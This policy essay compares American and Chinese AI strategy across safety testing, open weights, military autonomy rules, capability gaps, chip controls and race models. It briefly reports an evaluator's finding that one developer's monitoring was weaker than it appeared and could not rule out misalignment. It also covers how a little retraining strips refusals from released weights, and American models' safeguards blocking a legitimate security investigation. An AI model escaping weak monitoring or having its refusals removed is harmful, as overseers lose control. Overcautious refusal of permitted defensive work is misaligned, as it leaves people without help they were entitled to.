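METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. So even the company with the best safety grade depended largely on its models' limited abilities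 to keep the risk low, and those abilities are growing quickly.

Outsiders know about these failures because American companies and evaluators published them. If two companies each have ten incidents, and one reports eight while the other reports one, the more open company will look eight times as dangerous. A developer that never tests its models' hacking abilities cannot have a model escape from such a test. If a Chinese laboratory has no publicly known incidents, its models could be safer, or it could be running fewer tests or disclosing less.

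### Can Chinese companies borrow American safety work?

The plan Chorzempa described to Thompson was to "piggyback" on American work on security and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). This is sensible for published research, because a follower with few chips benefits greatly from not repeating others' failed experiments. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 evaluations already cite free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

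Some precautions are easy to copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Concordia AI and Z.ai, describes studies in which developers removed hazardous material from training data. The resulting models were much harder to retrain for harmful purposes and no worse at unrelated tasks.

Test results are harder to apply to another developer's model, because a finding about Claude is weak evidence about Kimi. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's data, training or tools. American companies also protect their models with account checks and filters on their own servers, but these don't protect a model that someone has downloaded.

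Copying American safety remedies also depends on timing. If a Chinese model reaches a dangerous ability six months after the leading American models, its developer can copy any remedy published by then. If the remedy takes a year, the Chinese model will have the ability for six months without it. METR's review suggests that for misalignment there may not yet be an adequate remedy to copy. Copying is a reasonable way to save on research, but it can't replace a company's tests of its own models, where Chinese developers have been weakest.

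### Is it safe to publish a model's weights?

A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues explain that a little further training can remove a model's refusals, and that whoever does this can share the altered version with people who lack the skill to do it themselves. Customising a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its safeguards by accident. The developer of an open model can't see misuse, block the user or force anyone to install a correction.

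Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so waiting for more information has value. Suppose publication would bring benefits worth 10 a month but carry a 5% chance of enabling harm equivalent to a loss of 1,000. A three-month trial with selected users would forgo benefits worth 30. If the trial had an 80% chance of revealing the danger when it exists, it would avoid an expected loss of 40 and be worthwhile. If the chance of harm were 3%, the trial would avoid an expected loss of only 24, so publishing immediately would be better.

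Z.ai followed this kind of process with GLM-5.3. It gave the model to vetted security partners first, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

Supporters of open weights reply that secrecy is also dangerous. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and check its developer's claims, and defenders can run it on their own machines. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the OpenAI attack because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. Tse and colleagues add that publishing a model creates little extra risk if people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. This argument weakens as Chinese models approach the frontier, since the American models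 with similar abilities are mostly closed and their developers can monitor them.

Openness also stops a few companies and governments from controlling who may use powerful AI. A developer could allow much of the scrutiny by giving selected researchers access to a closed model, but it would still choose who could use it. People who fear concentrated power more than misuse therefore have a reason to favour full publication even when staged access would be safer. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, although its guide also recommends suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line.

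Graham Webster infers in Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* that Chinese officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. China has since introduced new AI export controls, but Concordia AI says they do not mean the end of open weights. A Lawfare article suggests that neither government will be happy once anyone can download a powerful hacking system, which it says could be only months away.

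## How much AI risk do the two militaries accept?

American defence officials have said openly since January 2026 that they will accept imperfect AI to adopt it faster. Chinese officers want AI quickly too, but in their journals they worry about unreliable systems, poor data and machines that take decisions away from commanders. These published worries are weak evidence that China's army is more cautious in practice than America's, especially since it publishes so little else.

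### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the main American rules on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen is only semi-autonomous.

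The directive permits autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can do that by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Developers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't keep to the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

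Weapons that defend a base or ship against a sudden or massed attack don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive apparently still stands. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave officials 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have become public by early December.

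CSIS wants the new definition of autonomous weapons to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that hits them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing wording rather than replacing it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would adopt autonomous weapons quickly while preventing enemies from tricking them into hitting civilians or friendly troops.

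A Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If enacted, the provisions would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, but they don't specify what human judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

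### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough" were greater than those of "imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, but The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes him to mean the alignment of AI systems, and reports that the Navy's own strategy repeats the trade-off. Hegseth might instead have meant agreement among the department's offices, since the paragraph containing the phrase is about how quickly the department deploys AI.

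Hegseth's orders accept more risk on either reading. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that officials should eliminate, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy rather than statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. The Senate's bill is therefore more important than its modest contents suggest, because the board could not waive requirements that became law.

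Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which settles most trade-offs in advance. Suppose six months of testing would cut the chance of a disastrous failure from 5% to 1%, and such a failure would do 100 units of harm. Testing then prevents 4 units of harm on average. Suppose also that fighting a war without the new system would add 150 units of harm. If the chance of war in those six months is 2%, waiting adds 3 units on average and the military should test. If the chance is 10%, waiting adds 15 units and the military should deploy immediately. An official who assumes the war has already started will deploy immediately in both cases.

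The Pentagon has moved fastest with software. GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch six months earlier, according to The Decoder. They use it for anything from office work to planning combat operations.

Weapons have taken longer. The Replicator programme, which began in August 2023, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it reportedly delivered only hundreds. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could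 delegate existing powers if it didn't act.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was less willing than the Pentagon to accept some of these risks. It let the military use its model Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days, and Anthropic refused to drop either limit.

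On 27 February Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon also required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a security risk.

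Both sides said they were worried about AI failing in combat. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and worried that one might fire when it shouldn't. Better models could change that view, but they wouldn't remove Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance, which was that it violates rights. Hegseth feared that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation and keep a weapon from firing when it should.

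OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. It agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The published wording relied partly on Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI said later changes to the rules wouldn't loosen the contract's terms. One company's refusal does little to limit a military that can buy a similar model from another company.

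The courts have split over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse thought it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

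Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it has kept its limits. Other companies may find it harder to keep theirs. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy, and caps any waiver at one year.

No Chinese AI company is known to have had a public dispute like this with the military. The nearest case is Unitree, a robot maker that pledged with five foreign companies in 2022 not to arm their robots. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. The company has said it doesn't sell to the military, but it has little control over what a buyer attaches to a robot.

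### What does China's army want from AI?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is preparing for what it calls intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). Chinese strategists describe modern war as moving through stages. Mechanized war depended on tanks and aircraft, and "informatized" war on networks and precision weapons. In intelligentized war, AI helps commanders understand a battle and choose a response, and coordinates large numbers of unmanned weapons. Like Hegseth, these strategists expect the side that decides faster to have a large advantage.

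The Party has set long-range goals for the PLA as a whole. By 2027, its centenary, the PLA should have accelerated its mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation together. By 2035 it should have basically completed its modernisation, and by mid-century, usually taken to mean 2049, it should be a "world-class" force. The Party hasn't published a test for whether the PLA has met any of these goals, so outsiders can't tell how much AI a world-class force needs.

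The 2027 goal puts the most pressure on commanders. American intelligence officials say Xi has told the PLA to be ready by then to invade Taiwan, which doesn't mean he has decided to attack. A general who has to report progress in 2027 has a reason to rush, even if the plan for 2049 seems to allow plenty of time.

China's diplomats appear to take a stricter line on autonomous weapons than America's. In 2018 they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn beyond what people expect, so the ban would allow a drone with an off switch. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not.

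### What do Chinese military writers worry about?

The most detailed study is Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024). Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by officers and defence researchers. These officers and researchers complained about scarce and badly organised military data, weak sensors and networks, inadequate testing and vulnerability to cyberattack. Many also doubted that commanders could trust AI systems whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

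The PLA has a particular problem with data because it hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Suppose an AI system examines images of 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. It recognises 90% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers, so it reports 45 real launchers and about 100 false ones. If the enemy's trucks look different from those in the PLA's exercises and that 1% rises to 3%, it will report about 300 false ones. Hegseth's strategy describes two decades of American combat data as an advantage that no other military can copy, though most of it comes from wars against much weaker opponents than China.

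Chinese writers also worry about commanders losing authority to machines. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. A commander would then have to let machines decide or risk losing to an enemy who did. The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has argued that AI should assist commanders rather than replace them.

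### Would the Party rather trust officers or machines?

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and political commissars share authority with its commanders. Party leaders have good reason to dislike a weapon that acts before they can approve it, that they can't discipline afterwards as they could an officer, and that an enemy might deceive or take over.

China's leaders don't fully trust their officers. Dennis Blasko, a former American army attaché in Beijing, described the PLA's criticisms of itself in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). One slogan, the "five incapables", refers to officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Xi has also purged many senior generals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of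 Zhang Youxia, the PLA's highest-ranking general and one of the few who had seen combat.

AI could help with both problems by advising inexperienced officers and by letting headquarters watch and direct distant units. An American commander who loses contact with headquarters is supposed to use initiative. The Party, by contrast, may prefer software that follows a plan approved in Beijing, even if it handles surprises badly. Automation can therefore be compatible with central control, as long as it carries out decisions from the top instead of making its own.

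The *South China Morning Post* reported in June 2024 that researchers at a PLA college had built an AI commander to stand in for senior officers in computer war games. They confined it to the laboratory, where it has no real authority. The experiment gives the PLA some of the practice it lacks, but software that has learned from simulated battles may repeat its designers' mistakes.

### What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear weapons?

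On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. It was the first such statement the two leaders had made together, and neither gave up much by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

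The statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification and doesn't define human control. It also covers only the decision itself, so AI could still analyse warning data, recommend a response or choose targets. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A leader with ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning would formally be in control but might have no way to check the warning. The Pentagon says China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would make this problem matter more.

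American policy since 2022 has been broader than the joint statement, keeping a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. China has published no equivalent. The joint statement also doesn't cover conventional weapons, including AI systems that could make a rival's nuclear forces more vulnerable by finding its submarines or mobile launchers. The military crisis channel agreed in September 2026 might help the two sides explain an accident, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

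### How good is the evidence?

Americans argue about military AI in public, and anyone can read Hegseth's strategy, the senators' questions and the judges' opinions. But much of American practice is also secret. The January strategy and NSPM-11 both have classified annexes, and the Pentagon doesn't publish a list of the autonomous weapons that have passed its senior review.

Researchers who study the PLA depend mostly on journals and procurement notices. A journal article may reflect the PLA's views or only its author's, and an author who wants funding for better data has a reason to stress how bad the data is. Chinese authors also read American work closely, so some of their worries may come from it. Procurement notices are more concrete. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found civilian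 companies and universities among the suppliers. But a notice shows what a unit ordered, and outsiders rarely learn whether it worked or what commanders let it do. The most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear in the notices.

We can be fairly confident that the Pentagon's stated tolerance for AI failures rose in 2026, and that Chinese specialists see many of the same dangers as their American counterparts. The Party probably also cares more than the Pentagon about keeping decisions at the top, though this is less certain. Any answer to whether the PLA would field an unreliable weapon sooner than the American military is close to a guess, because the PLA hasn't had to choose between a late weapon and a faulty one in a major war for more than forty years.

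## How have these differences shaped the pace and direction of AI?

American companies have led in developing the most advanced models, and Chinese companies have followed several months behind with mostly open models. China's shortage of chips explains much of the lag, but less of the country's emphasis on using AI in factories and devices, which began well before the shortage.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

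The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of that index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 use several methods. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tests a Chinese model and looks for an earlier American one with a similar overall score. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares hacking ability alone, most recently on three new simulated networks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days an open-weight model took to reach a score that a closed model already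 had.

Other measures give the gap in points or per cent instead of time. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Caixin Global (2026) reports a figure from Stanford University's AI Index.

| Source | Date | Model | Gap to the American or closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
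| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, hacking only | December 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, roughly as in July |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| 虎嗅网 | December 2026 | MiniMax-M4 | 18 points (47 against 65) |
| Caixin Global | April 2026 | Best models | 2.7% |

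Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in British and American hacking tests in July, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet Lawfare's account of a joint evaluation put the same model only about six months behind. Both findings can be true if American models improved very quickly in those six months.

The measured gap also depends on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one high-school mathematics contest and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. On CAISI's own private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, and the software test is hard enough that a better model can still score clearly higher.

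Stanford's 2.7% is particularly hard to interpret. Earlier editions of the AI Index took this comparison from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the 2026 edition did the same, 2.7% is about 40 points on a rating of 1,500, and voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, but this may be roughly the same figure rounded up.

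The Artificial Analysis gap grew from four points in January to 18 in December, partly because the firm changed its tests, giving more weight to private questions and long agent tasks. But on the new tests alone, the gap widened from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. A few American releases close together could cause a jump like that, so it may not last.

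Most of these estimates are consistent with a lag of three to eight months, but they cover only released models and compare only the leaders. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against dozens of strong Chinese ones, so China's progress depends less on any single company.

### Downloads, robots and users

China is ahead in open-weight models. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, and that developers on the site now upload more adaptations of Chinese models than of American ones. The download lead was small when researchers from MIT and Hugging Face measured it in late 2025, with Chinese models making up about 17% of downloads over the previous year and American ones just under 16%. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because a company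 can download a model once and serve a million customers, while an automated test may download the same model every night.

China also has far more factory robots. CSIS counts 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States. Since China has about four times as many people, that is only about a quarter more robots per person. Which country has more robots per factory worker depends on how China's factory workers are counted. The International Federation of Robotics put China ahead in 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees to America's 295, but this implies a Chinese manufacturing workforce of only about 37 million. Broader counts exceed 100 million, which would put America ahead. Many of these robots repeat a fixed routine and use little AI.

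Consumer devices are better evidence of AI in daily use. Brookings describes a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate other apps by itself, and says several Chinese companies have moved faster on such phones than Apple or Google. The assistants have already had trouble accessing WeChat and other major apps.

Surveys of AI adoption contradict one another. CSIS compares three:

- In July 2024 the software company SAS and the pollster Coleman Parkes found that 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones were using generative AI. American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing it.
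- In March 2025 McKinsey found almost no difference, with 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America.
- In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of China's working-age people used AI, against 26.3% of America's.

Adoption rates can differ widely depending on whether a survey counts organisations or people. Suppose 80 of 100 equally large firms use AI, but only one worker in ten at each of those firms does. Adoption is then 80% among firms but 8% among workers. Microsoft also starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for what they miss, which is difficult in China, where people mostly use Chinese apps on their phones. A Chinese state body, the China Internet Network Information Center, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than three times the 150 million that Microsoft's estimate implies. Its count for December 2025, published in 2026, was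 602 million. The center presumably defines a user more loosely than Microsoft does.

These surveys therefore can't establish that China leads in diffusion, even though diffusion is its government's top priority. CSIS thinks China's low use of cloud computing makes it harder for companies there to adopt and upgrade AI, whereas the American companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world's cloud market.

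### American chip controls

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the administration banned those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 before reversing that decision within months. In December 2025, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers.

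By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of Nvidia chips to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). But in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few of the chips had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

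Chinese companies want more computing power than they have. By late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that American rules allow, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Companies that preferred small models would have no reason to pay these prices or order so many cards. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that its models were as large as its resources allowed.

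### How do companies manage with fewer chips?

Chinese developers have produced strong models with surprisingly little computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a sixteenth of the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-5, although it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150. That five-point gap is smaller than the roughly eight-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

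Developers save computation in several ways.

- A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only a few of its internal sections. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, which cuts the arithmetic by about nine-tenths. The chips still have to hold the whole model in memory.
- Sparse attention limits how much earlier text a model consults. In an ordinary model, each word-fragment looks back at every earlier one, so a text of 100,000 fragments needs about five billion comparisons. If each fragment looks at only 2,048 others, the total falls to about 205 million, plus a cheaper scan to choose them.
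- Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3-235B needs 470 gigabytes, or four H200s. At 4 bits it needs about 118 gigabytes and just fits on one.
- Distillation trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, so the developer avoids some of the cost of discovering how to produce them.

American laboratories use these methods too, but a company short of chips has more reason to perfect them. Distillation is the most disputed method, because the stronger model often belongs to a competitor. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar cases. Brookings thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, since Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations that American AI leaders acknowledge.

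tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America, such as smuggled chips and distilled answers. Nobody has measured the two shares well. To the extent that Chinese laboratories learn from American models, American investors are paying for some of China's progress as well as America's.

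Efficient training doesn't guarantee a cheap product. In December 虎嗅网 reported that GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. A model with low prices can still be expensive if it needs many more steps to finish a job. If other Chinese models also cost more per task than their American rivals, their makers will lose one of their main selling points.

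### Why does Beijing keep out chips its companies want?

In August some Chinese companies received their first H200s under case-by-case import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne reports that by November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports.

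The computing power lost with those 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong is about five times DeepSeek's total, based on an estimate cited by 虎嗅网. According to that estimate, a leading American laboratory has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. One B300 does roughly as much arithmetic as two and a half H200s.

China's refusal to import chips looks like patience. Suppose that refusing costs China 20 a year for five years, because its AI improves more slowly, and then earns it 20 a year for the next ten, because its chip industry is stronger. At a discount rate of 8%, the gain is worth 91 today and the cost 80, so refusing is worthwhile. At 20%, the rate of a less patient government, the gain is worth 34 and the cost 60, so the government should let the chips in.

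But an impatient government might also refuse if it distrusted Washington. If there were a 30% chance each year that America would stop the sales for good, the expected loss from refusing the imports would fall from 60 to 26 at a 20% discount rate, below the gain of 34. Washington's reversals over the H20 give Beijing good reason for distrust.

Several other motives could lead to the same policy. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about alleged hidden controls in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. Domestic chipmakers gain from protection and may have lobbied for it. Officials who don't expect AGI soon would also see little harm in a delay.

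The policy's details suggest that Beijing wants some speed as well as independence. AsiaOne cites a report that officials would allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. Nvidia's advantage is most useful in training, while running models gives domestic chipmakers a large and steady market. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) also saw the approvals as a temporary way to ease the training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the aim. If companies can use the rest of their allowance in data centres abroad, the import limits also hold China back less than the stock in Hong Kong suggests.

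The H200 case is therefore better evidence that Beijing wants independence than that it has a low discount rate.

China's shortage of computing power probably explains most of the difference in pace, although some of that shortage has been Beijing's own choice since 2026. American investors' appetite for risk also matters, because access to chips alone wouldn't have led hyperscalers to spend more than $700 billion in one year. The difference in direction has older causes. China has bought more industrial robots than any other country every year since 2013, nine years before the chip controls, and it would probably be putting AI into factories even if it had all the chips it wanted.

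### Which strategy is better, and when?

The answer depends on when AGI arrives and on what its owners need to benefit from it. They might mainly need computing power, for instance to run millions of AI researchers, or they might mainly need factories, robots and companies that can put AGI to use. The table gives invented values to each country's current strategy, allowing for how long the gains take to arrive.

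| | Gains depend mainly on compute | Gains depend mainly on wide deployment |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | America 100, China 30 | America 60, China 50 |
| AGI late | America 40, China 50 | America 30, China 60 |

If AGI comes soon and compute decides who benefits, America does much better than China. Its companies would have the best models and the chips to run many copies of them. China would have turned away chips just before they became most valuable, and it could distill only the models that American companies chose to release.

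If AGI comes soon but needs wide deployment, the race between America and China is closer. An American company would probably build it first, but China might have something similar within months and could put it into more factories. America's strength in cloud computing would help its offices and software companies, but the country might lose its lead in manufacturing.

If AGI comes late and depends on compute, China's chip industry will matter a great deal. By then America's current chips will be obsolete, though its companies will have kept their skills and many of their buildings. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as America, so its patience will have been worthwhile if it also learns to make competitive chips. Otherwise it will have given up years of better AI for no benefit, and the two figures in that cell should be reversed.

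China's best case is that AGI arrives late and the gains come from deploying AI. American investors would then lose heavily, and the wider economy might too. CSIS notes that, excluding information-processing equipment and software, a category that includes data centres, American GDP grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. China would have useful products much sooner, though they might not be profitable. Total profits in its electric car industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024.

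China's advantage in the deployment cases is an assumption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained most from major technologies by spreading them widely rather than inventing them first. This argument seems to favour Beijing's strategy, but Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

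If the two columns are equally likely, a risk-neutral government should prefer the American strategy whenever it puts the chance of early AGI above one in three. For a cautious government that values each outcome by its square root, the threshold is about 37%. With these numbers, a government's caution affects the choice much less than its forecast does. An impatient government would have more reason to choose the American strategy, because it would place less value on everything in the bottom row.

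### Are the strategies converging?

Each country has begun to copy parts of the other's strategy. Several Chinese laboratories share the American goal of AGI. In America, Trump's AI Action Plan supports open models, and OpenAI and Google have released smaller ones. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026, but Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American company that wants the best downloadable model still has a good reason to choose a Chinese one.

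Chinese developers may become less open as their models improve. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't publish its weights until November. Commentators have discussed whether Beijing will restrict China's best models, though Concordia AI doesn't expect China's new export controls to end open releases. If Beijing kept the strongest models at home, it would give up some influence abroad to protect a technical lead, as Washington has done with chips since 2022.

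The two countries remain furthest apart in compute. A Chinese laboratory can quickly adopt an American goal, but it needs the approval of at least one government, and usually two, to get a million advanced chips.

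## How do patience and risk tolerance change a race between two countries?

The leading and trailing countries in a race have different reasons to take risks, even if both want the same things. Game theorists have built simple models to work out those reasons. The models help show how much the countries' behaviour could differ without any difference in national character. Because the numbers in them are invented, the models can't predict what the United States or China will do.

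### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's level of precautions. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

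A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff ranges from 1, when there is no hostility between the teams, to 0, when they are so hostile that a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

In one case, two fully hostile teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader took complete precautions, the laggard could win by setting its own just below 0.7. To prevent that, the leader has to cut its precautions to 0.3, where the laggard couldn't overtake even by dropping all of its own. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams were half as hostile, the leader could keep its precautions at 0.6, because the laggard would expect a payoff of 0.3 from losing and no more than that from overtaking.

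Armstrong and his co-authors' formulas give the following chances of disaster when skill ranges from 0 to 2.

| | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half hostility | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full hostility | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility and extra competitors make this race more dangerous. More surprisingly, information can too, because two teams that know they are close have a strong reason to take risks, more than a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead. The danger falls as skill becomes more important, because a team then gains relatively little by dropping precautions.

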